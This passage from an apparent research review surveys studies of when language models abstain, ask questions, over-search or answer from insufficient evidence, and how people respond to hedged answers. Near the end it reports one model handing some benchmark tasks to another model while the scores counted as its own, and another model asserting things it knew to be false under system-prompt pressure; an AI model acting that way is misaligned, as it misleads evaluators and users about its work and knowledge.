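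Ren and colleagues also describe two common mistakes. In a problem about how much chocolate two people make in a day, neither person's rate is given, but models often attribute the gap to their own inability to find the values. Models also called a question vague when it was about which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a certain leap day, even though the page's edit history contains a definite answer. The first mistake might lead an assistant to search the web for a number that only the user could supply, and the second might lead it to ask the user for needless clarification.

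Extended reasoning lowered the score for model uncertainty on math in all five sizes of Qwen3 that Ren and colleagues tested. They suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to expect a solution, so a model that fails to find one attributes the failure to the question. The effect on factual questions was mixed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test's wording made them choose between two causes that can occur together. Ren and colleagues also improved the scores of two small models with extra training, so the weakness can be reduced.

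### Asking for everything that is missing

Sometimes the assistant needs more than one missing fact. Suppose it knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether the animal has gills is enough to identify a shark, but to identify a turtle the assistant also has to ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Zitnik Lab studied such problems with a test called MT-InfoSeek. It has 5,251 problems in logic, math, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game Twenty Questions. Except in Twenty Questions, they removed up to four facts from each problem and knew exactly which ones the model needed. The model could ask for one fact at a time and had to decide when to stop and answer. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models.

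Scoring only the final answer would have hidden the problem, because a model can answer correctly without enough information. Huang and colleagues note that on an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone. They therefore recorded separately whether a model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer and whether its answer was correct.

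The models treated only 0.6% of the incomplete logic puzzles as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many they needed about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many they needed helped only a little. When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts, the models solved the puzzles, so poor reasoning didn't cause these errors.

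Models that asked for a useless fact first and a needed one second gathered enough evidence nearly as often as models that started well. Persistence mattered more than a good first question, especially when several facts were missing. In the medical problems, the order of the questions also mattered, because whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually gathered every fact.

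Calculating the value of each question separately could make early stopping worse. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, two yes-or-no questions would identify the right one, and each question subtracts 0.1 from the score. If a wrong answer scores −4, the assistant should still stay silent after one reply, because its confidence is only 1/2. The first question therefore appears worthless and the assistant won't ask it, although asking both would be worth 0.8. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR evaluate only one step ahead, so both can make this mistake.

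In MT-InfoSeek, every question counts the same and most replies are clear. The results therefore show that models are poor at working out what information they need, but not whether they would pester a real user with questions.

### Searching too much

An assistant might as well search whenever it is unsure, because searching doesn't take up the user's attention as asking a question does. But a search nearly always returns something, and more passages on the right topic can make an unanswerable question look answerable.

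Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones asked about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). Nine models answered the questions with and without access to Wikipedia. When they had access, they could search up to ten times per question.

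On average, searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response. Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Across the other eight, the rate fell by only about 2.5 percentage points. For most models, the gain in accuracy was much larger than the loss in abstention.

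When Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and leveled off after about seven, while its abstention rate kept falling and its costs kept rising. When six of the models searched a noisy collection of web text instead of Wikipedia, their cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high because they kept searching.

What the search returned made a big difference. When every relevant passage seemed to support some answer to an unanswerable question, the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When every such passage indicated that there was no answer, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Passages of the second kind were rare, because people mostly write about what is known. (Xie and colleagues sorted the questions by what the search happened to return, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions.)

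These findings are consistent with Good's theorem. A reader who weighed each passage correctly would lose only time by seeing another one. The models did worse on unanswerable questions because they treated passages that came close to an answer as if they contained one.

Abstention rates were lowest on the missing-context questions, at 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it. A search can't show which Georgia the user meant. Still, some of these failures may be harmless. OpenAI's guideline would probably allow the answer "Tbilisi, if you mean the country", much as it allows the guess about Rochester, but a test that rewards only abstention might mark it wrong.

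Telling models that they could abstain helped. Across six models with search, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The cost per correct response dropped by about a quarter.

A search system can also have an explicit rule for stopping. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, describe a system that sorts passages into supportive, background and irrelevant, identifies what is missing or in conflict, and writes a new search to address it. It answers once the evidence is sufficient. It abstains if it reaches its limit of five or six rounds and key points are still unsupported and most of the passages it finds are irrelevant. The system answered more questions correctly than simpler systems did, but the scoring counted only correct answers,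 so it is unclear how reliably it abstains when it should.

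## Whether models can tell that relevant evidence is not enough

An assistant must notice that its evidence falls short before it can decide to withhold an answer, hedge it, answer part of the question or look for more evidence. Some models miss the shortfall, and others notice it but answer anyway. Most tests record only the final answer, so they can't distinguish these failures. The difference matters because an instruction or a separate check can help a model act on a shortfall it has noticed, but can't do much if the model hasn't noticed it.

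### Early tests

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 dataset, tested whether models could recognize that a paragraph doesn't answer a question. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) describes how the dataset's designers altered questions with negations, swapped names or impossible conditions so that the paragraph no longer implied an answer. In one example, the paragraph mentions a "move to Holyrood in 2004", and the question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004.

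Fact-checking researchers took a similar step in the same year with FEVER, a dataset that sorts claims into supported, refuted and "not enough information". *CHEF* (2022), a Chinese dataset with the same three labels, also uses "not enough information" for claims that fact-checkers rated "mostly true" or "partially true", even though there may be plenty of evidence about them. Systems still perform very poorly on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on them.

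Wen, Howe and Wang tested six models, including GPT-4o, and told them to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o abstained on 83.5% of the unanswerable questions and 5.1% of the answerable ones. It barely distinguished the two on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts. The researchers treated a PubMedQA question as unanswerable if its correct answer was "maybe". GPT-4o abstained on 38.2% of these questions and 30.1% of those with a definite answer.

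When the researchers replaced the abstracts with random ones, GPT-4o abstained on every PubMedQA question. It could easily tell when a text was about something else, but not when a text on the right subject was inconclusive. This comparison is rough because only about 50 of the 500 questions had "maybe" as the answer. A random passage was also better than no passage at getting GPT-4o to abstain, with rates of 100% and 40% on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions.

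### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions are about things nobody knows, and others rest on a false premise or outdated information. Many leave out something essential. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" omits the dog's weight, which is needed to calculate the dose.

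A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified whether each response abstained, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Caveats and partial answers counted as abstention, as did "I don't know", so a reply such as "5 mg for each kilogram, so what does she weigh?" should pass. Because the definition was so broad, the low scores are more concerning than they would be under a narrower one.

Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Models that answered more questions correctly did not necessarily abstain better.

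Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek R1 Distill, based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in math and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and went on to answer. Letting s1.1 think for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

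The models' written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. This suggests that part of the problem is a failure to act on doubt, though written reasoning doesn't always reliably show how a model reached its answer.

To find out where the problem starts, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. After the first stage, which trained the model to imitate example responses, it abstained much less often on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such questions were rare among the examples. A later stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers to problems such as math questions, reduced abstention overall. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

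The 24% figure comes from two pairs of open models from early 2025 or before. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects, so the figure doesn't establish that reasoning always hurts. But newer models still have the problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models answered most solvable questions correctly but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information.

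The same paper measured how often models recognized that information was missing and how often they then abstained. Reinforcement learning narrowed but did not close the gap between the two rates. Qwen3-Thinking recognized that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but abstained in 63.6%. For a DeepSeek R1 Distill model, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%.

### Judging passages and answering from them

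Joren and colleagues found a similar gap with supplied documents. They built an automatic rater by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether a set of passages was enough to answer a question. They instructed the model to list the steps needed to reach an answer, check any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and then give a verdict.

To test the rater, people labeled 115 hard cases, many with passages that mention the subject of the question without answering it. The rater agreed with 93% of the labels when its prompt included one worked example, and with 87% when it didn't. A program that only searched the passages for the known correct answer agreed with 81%. With only 115 cases, the rater's true accuracy with the example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%, but even a model from 2024 could judge sufficiency well when that was its only task.

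Models did much worse when they had to answer the question. The table gives results for hard questions that people had labeled as having insufficient context.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

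When asked to rate whether context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified insufficient context about nine times in ten, but when answering as an assistant, it gave a wrong answer to 40% of the questions with insufficient context. It seems the model could recognize insufficient context but didn't do so reliably unless asked.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They averaged the states for contexts that contained the answer and subtracted the average for contexts that didn't, which gave them a direction along which to score new contexts. A cut-off on this score correctly classified contexts about 83% of the time, and accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on average on a dataset they hadn't used to find the direction. On that new dataset, the score still did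 better than asking the model whether its context was enough. So the model can hold usable information about missing evidence that neither its answer nor its own judgment of the context reflects.

### How documents change abstention

Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less when given documents, and suggest that having any context at all makes models more confident. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

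Gemini's drop in abstention is much weaker evidence of a problem than the wrong answers in the table above. The drop seems to have been measured on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so it was reasonable for Gemini to decline them all when it had no documents. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a perfect judge of sufficiency would have abstained on 22.6%, not far above Gemini's 18.6%.

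Models also gave many right answers from insufficient context. On three common benchmarks, the strongest models did so for 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that models already knew many of the answers from training, but they found several others:

- Some questions have few possible answers. A guess at whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year has a good chance of being right.
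- The passages may supply one fact and the model another. One context listed the actresses in the film *Claudine's Return* but not who had played which role in the series *Married... with Children*, which the model had to remember.
- The model may make a small inference that the passages don't spell out, such as that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
- The model may guess which meaning of an ambiguous question the test's authors had in mind.
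- The rater, or the model that graded the answers, may have made a mistake.

An assistant may have good grounds for answering if it remembers the missing fact, but not if it is only guessing yes or no. If it answers from memory, it could tell the user which part it remembered. The rate of right answers also depends heavily on the questions. It was only 8% to 23% on the set in the table, for which Joren and colleagues chose questions that depend on the context.

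Many answers were right even when the rater found the context insufficient, so abstaining in every such case would discard useful answers. Joren and colleagues combined the rater's verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. To measure the confidence of open models, they had each model answer a question 20 times and then judge repeatedly whether the answers were correct. This would have been too expensive for proprietary models, so they asked those models for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. A smaller, cheaper model judged whether the context was sufficient.

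They fed both signals into logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of an outcome. In general form, if *r* is the estimated chance that the answer is right,

log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × *s*

where *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and the method learns *a*, *b* and *c* from examples. The system releases answers with a high enough *r*. If *c* is positive, an answer with sufficient context needs less confidence to pass than one without.

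At the same coverage, this filter usually gave higher selective accuracy than confidence alone. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at its most cautious settings, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. The sufficiency verdict added nothing for Gemma on the Musique benchmark, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right and *c* came out as 0.

Joren and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with documents, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. On Musique, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA.

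The choice of training examples may explain this. About 55% of the Musique questions that Joren and colleagues tested had insufficient context. If the training questions were similar, roughly 700 of them had insufficient context but still came with a definite answer. The model would then have seen more examples of answering from insufficient evidence than of abstaining. The "I don't know" examples did have some effect, since the model fine-tuned without them never abstained.

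### Pages that name only the disease family

Joren and colleagues treat all insufficient context alike, but Rayeed and colleagues asked whether the way it falls short matters. They suspected that models are more likely to guess when a passage narrows down the answer than when it reveals nothing about it, and they named this behavior CLADE, for Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence.

The main test has 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or which patients must not take it. Each question offers five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Models answered once without text and once with a page from Wikipedia and medical abstracts. The page either named the disease, named only its family, or named neither. The main analysis keeps the 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right answer, because naming the family does little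 to rule those out.

| Model | Abstained, neither named | Abstained, only family named | Abstained, disease named | Accuracy of answers, only family named | Accuracy of answers, disease named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 24.5% | 59.4% | 95.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 7.5% | 45.5% | 83.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 19.8% | 53.3% | 90.6% |

Some of the difference could come from the questions, since each kind of page goes with a different set of facts. Rayeed and colleagues therefore measured how much each page changed a model's behavior on the same question. Compared with no page, an uninformative page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and a page naming only the family raised it by 14.7. Their main result is this 13.8-point gap, which represents additional answers given with the family-only page. Wrong answers account for 7.7 of those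 points and right answers for 6.1.

The effect was 22.1 points for OLMo, 18.2 for Granite and only 1.1 for Qwen, which already abstained much less on the family-only questions before it was given any page. The effect was largest when the family had 20 or fewer members. A short list of candidates makes a guess more likely to be right, so answering somewhat more often is reasonable.

Moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, shows how the behavior looks in practice. The page mentions that it treats pneumonia but not which kind, and the expected answer is *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the wider test chose another bacterial pneumonia, one of them with a confidence of 1.00. (Some chose Legionnaires' disease, which moxifloxacin does treat, although the database behind the test doesn't list it. Strict grading therefore exaggerates the errors a little.)

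### Editing the page to find the cause

To show that the family name itself causes the drop in abstention, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose page named the right disease. They made two altered copies of each page. In one, they replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, so "familial hyperlipidemia" might become "hyperlipidemia". In the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. They left the question and options unchanged. The table shows the results averaged across the three models.

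| Version of the page | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, naming the disease | 70.2% | 19.2% | 10.5% |
| Disease replaced by its family | 49.3% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| Sentences deleted | 36.9% | 48.2% | 14.9% |

Neither altered page contained the answer, but the models abstained 17.4 points less when the family name remained. The facts and questions were identical, so the family name must have caused the difference.

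The editing test also complicates the warning about bad guesses. Keeping the family name raised right answers by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.1, so about 70% of the extra answers were right. A likely reason is that these drugs' pages originally named the disease, and models tend to recall such facts better. Qwen2.5-7B showed this pattern in a separate check without any page, recalling 65.7% of the facts that Wikipedia named exactly and 39.6% of those for which Wikipedia gave only the family. The family name can help a model recall a fact it has learned, but it can also prompt a blind guess when the model hasn't learned the fact.

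Rayeed and colleagues repeated the main test with 900 questions about which species eat, hunt, infest or pollinate which others, and found that the models mostly guessed blindly. Abstention fell by a similar amount, 14.3 points, but wrong answers rose by 11.6 points and right answers by only 2.7. When the page named only the genus or family, the models' answers were right 22% to 28% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking one of five species at random. According to the page on the American painted lady butterfly, for example, its larvae eat plants of the genus *Antennaria*, but all five species offered as answers belonged to that genus. All three models abstained without the page, but OLMo and Granite each chose a wrong species when they were given it.

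The models were confident in these guesses even when they were wrong. On the disease questions, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had an average confidence of 77% to 99% in their wrong answers from pages that named only the family. Using a larger model didn't help either. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was right in 58.4% of its answers from such pages, compared with 59.4% for the version with 7 billion.

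Multiple choice may make the behavior look worse, since the models couldn't give the family as their answer. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from 120 questions, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the family. Between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the family instead, which is the right response if the case for partial answers holds. So some models can match their answers to the evidence when the format allows it, though most of their answers here did not.

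Models also have this problem with images, which are closer to the blurred pill bottle example. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses pairs of inputs that show the same scene with and without the visual evidence needed to answer a question. Models still answered 30% to 71% of the time without that evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 54.8% of questions correctly with the evidence but handled both inputs in a pair properly only 17.4% of the time.

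### Missing, misleading and partial evidence

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan also kept the question fixed and changed the passages. To create misleading evidence, he took a correct passage and replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", he replaced the correct singer, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer. He then mixed the altered passage with four others that didn't contain the answer. For missing evidence, he used five passages on related subjects, none with the answer.

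In the test, three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) were told to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence, but an average of 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. When they answered these instead of abstaining, they repeated the planted name 63% of the time.

Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient reduced the rate only to 37.8%. Setiawan argues that this instruction makes the model check whether there is enough information, and that a fluent false passage passes that check. With the instruction, the models answered about 20% of the misleading cases in HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, compared with 63% in the simpler Natural Questions dataset. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain between facts, so the models notice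 an inconsistency rather than a falsehood.

Comparing the model's answer with the one it gave without any passages cut the rate of answering misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions that models answered from good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. A small model's memory has too many gaps to serve as a check on its documents.

The *Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no distinction with five levels of evidence. One level, as Mohammadi describes it, is partial support from which a model can still infer the answer. The scale separates this from evidence that leaves the matter open, which a yes-or-no label can't do. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too readily when evidence conflicts. Like the tests by Setiawan and by Joren and colleagues, however, the benchmark scores each response only as a whole.

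### Why an instruction sometimes works

An instruction to abstain was enough to make models abstain on Setiawan's missing-evidence questions, and a similar sentence almost entirely stopped models from filling gaps in Mohammadi's three-part questions. In both cases, the model only had to recognize that the supplied text didn't address something, which is fairly easy. Setiawan's set-up also helped, because every prompt told the models to use only the passages and every response had to include a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Even without further instruction, Llama and Qwen answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence.

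Such an instruction is a poor defense against a false passage, because a model that sticks to the text will repeat what it states.

When a page names only a disease family, the model has to notice that this is nearly the right kind of answer but not specific enough. Rayeed and colleagues added a sentence telling models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category of diseases. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but it also rose by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, where the instruction didn't apply.

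OLMo changed the most, and Granite hardly changed. OLMo's abstention rate rose from 18.1% to 56.3% on pages with only the family and from 7.5% to 27.4% on pages with the disease. Its odds of abstaining became about five or six times as high in both cases, so it had become more cautious in general without getting much better at telling the pages apart.

A higher abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify them, unless the rate rises less on comparable answerable questions. Setiawan's instruction also reduced the share of answerable questions that models answered from good passages, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the lost answers had been correct. Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt, which described when to abstain, worked better. It raised abstention on unanswerable questions without causing many more needless refusals.

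The format of the test may also explain why the instruction failed for Rayeed and colleagues. They read each model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to F, so the model had no chance to reason first. Joren and colleagues' rater, by contrast, worked through a list of questions before reaching a verdict. Reasoning about sufficiency didn't help much with Setiawan's false passages, but those passages did contain an answer. It might help more with a family name, where carefully comparing the question with the page would reveal the mismatch.

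Small changes in a conversation can also greatly change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models partial evidence after different kinds of hint. When an earlier assistant message confidently stated an answer, Gemma abstained 14.3 points less often than with no hint. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 38 points more often and Qwen3.5 15.4 points more often. The request to confirm the claim may partly explain this rise, since "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the hint. An abstention rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model abstains in another conversation.

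### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, or large models from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at noticing when evidence is insufficient, but the published figures mostly concern facts that models recall without documents.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows that higher factual accuracy doesn't ensure better abstention. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Some of its results may include another model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index to Claude Opus 4.8, and that the firm counted those responses in its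 scores.

Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, were more encouraging. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report, the model did better than every other Claude model tested on almost all measures of honesty. Anthropic defines honesty to include not guessing when confidence is low.

Results for later models are mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts to assert things it knew to be false, which is a different fault from guessing on weak evidence.

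None of these results shows whether a model can tell when a relevant document doesn't contain enough to answer the question. Recall tests measure whether a model can tell what it remembers. When it answers from a document, it must also judge what the text supports, and a passage on the right subject can make it less cautious than it would be from memory alone.

A test from July 2026 comes closer. It gave clinical questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Its main prompt told the models to list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked, judge whether what they had was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) found that the improvement in safety depended on the judge and the loss of helpfulness on the model. This shows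 that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness remains in better models, but it doesn't settle how well the models recognized insufficient evidence.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would give current frontier models the same question with progressively stronger evidence. For lovastatin, the first page might mention no disease, the second might name hyperlipidemia, and the third familial hyperlipidemia. A fourth might name the wrong disease, to separate false evidence from insufficient evidence. The facts would need to be obscure or newly invented so models couldn't answer from memory.

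*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) already uses chains of this kind. It checks whether a model abstains until the evidence becomes sufficient and answers from then on. A model that always answers passes every case with sufficient evidence but gets no credit for switching at the right point. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on pairs with different answer options but the same evidence, so it doesn't measure whether models respond to a change in evidence.

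Models should respond in their own words, so that "a form of hyperlipidemia, but the page doesn't specify which" can count as a good answer. In a separate conversation, the researchers should ask the same model whether the page is enough to identify the disease. If it correctly says no but still names a specific disease when asked the original question, it can detect the shortfall but doesn't use that in its answer. If it gets both wrong, it hasn't detected the shortfall. With about 400 questions at each level of evidence, the margin of error on each rate would be at most 5 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect as large as the 13.8 points that Rayeed and colleagues found in small models.

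## How readers respond to hedges, refusals and questions

Each of the four views makes an assumption about readers. The case for withholding an answer assumes that people treat a hedged guess much like a firm answer, while the case for marking uncertainty assumes that they don't. The case for partial answers assumes that readers take in a gap once the assistant names it. The case for asking first accounts for the time a question takes, but assumes that the question doesn't change how people treat the answer.

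Researchers have tested several of these assumptions, mostly on paid volunteers recruited online. Some asked people how much they trusted an assistant, and others measured reliance, meaning whether people used its answers. Reliance matters more for safety, because someone can say they distrust an assistant and still take the tablets it recommended. Reliance does harm only when the answer is wrong, and researchers then call it overreliance.

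### Hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players saw only the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after either a confident opening or a plain one, such as "The answer is", and chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

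The players probably responded to hedges about as strongly as readers ever would, since they had nothing else to go on and could look up an answer without penalty. The result for plain openings is more useful. An assistant that names one of two possible drugs without comment will sound sure of its answer, even if it never claims to be.

In a larger experiment from 2024, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups could read whole answers from a search assistant that got half of the questions right, and a fourth group had no assistant. For two of the groups with the assistant, half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

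| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "there is uncertainty", but comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group makes this less clear. Agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones in the impersonal group, but only from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group. Perhaps the first-person hedges made people warier of every answer, including the unhedged ones.

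The same data show roughly how much a hedge protects people. On the questions that the assistant got wrong, people with no assistant were wrong 35% of the time. In the impersonal group, people were wrong 67% of the time when the assistant's wrong answer had no hedge and 52% when it had one. The hedge therefore removed 15 of the 32 extra percentage points, or about half. In the first-person group, it removed 8 of 21.

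This falls between the two kinds of reader in the case for marking uncertainty. With the made-up values used there, an assistant should give a hedged answer when its confidence, *p*, is above about 0.56 if readers heed hedges, and above 0.75 if they ignore them. If hedges have half their full effect, a hedged right answer is worth 0.9 and a hedged wrong one −2, so answering is better than silence when 0.9*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* above about 0.69.

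People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the assistant again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), though they rated it no less trustworthy.

Villavicencio and colleagues used similar measures in a newer experiment and found less benefit. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

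None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The group without one got 65.7% right, and the other three got between 61.7% and 64.8%. Highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and ran a web search on 25% instead of 34%. Reported trust was about the same in all four groups, so these changes would not have shown up in a survey alone.

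The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the different results. Villavicencio and colleagues tested graphics instead of sentences, and they used whatever scores the model produced. They suggest that overconfident scores may have limited the benefit. With only 48 people per group, they could also have missed a modest effect. Their results show that adding information about uncertainty can make people check less, but they don't show that accurate hedges fail.

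### The same hedge in different settings

The effect of a phrase such as "I believe it's" depends on context. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran further versions of the trivia game with 50 people in each experiment. Players relied less on moderately confident phrases from an agent that usually sounded certain than on those from one that usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7% on average.

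How often people rely on an answer also varies with its language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who played half of the game in English and half in their other language. Players relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

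A likely reason is that hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. If so, a model that hedges more in Japanese, as GPT-4o did, won't necessarily make its users more careful. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident wording by the rate at which GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, and got an 11.7% chance of relying on a wrong answer in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, which had to be true in the game because they never saw the answers.

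The English figure of 66% is also well below the 90% from the earlier game. The participants and phrases differed, so neither number is a reliable estimate of how often people in general accept a confident answer. The finding that people rely on plain answers at least as much as emphatic ones is better supported, since Rathi and colleagues saw it too.

People also learn from an assistant's record. In another version of the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues told players after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. For one group of 25, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. For another, it hedged five right answers. After that, Marvin's wording matched its answers for both groups.

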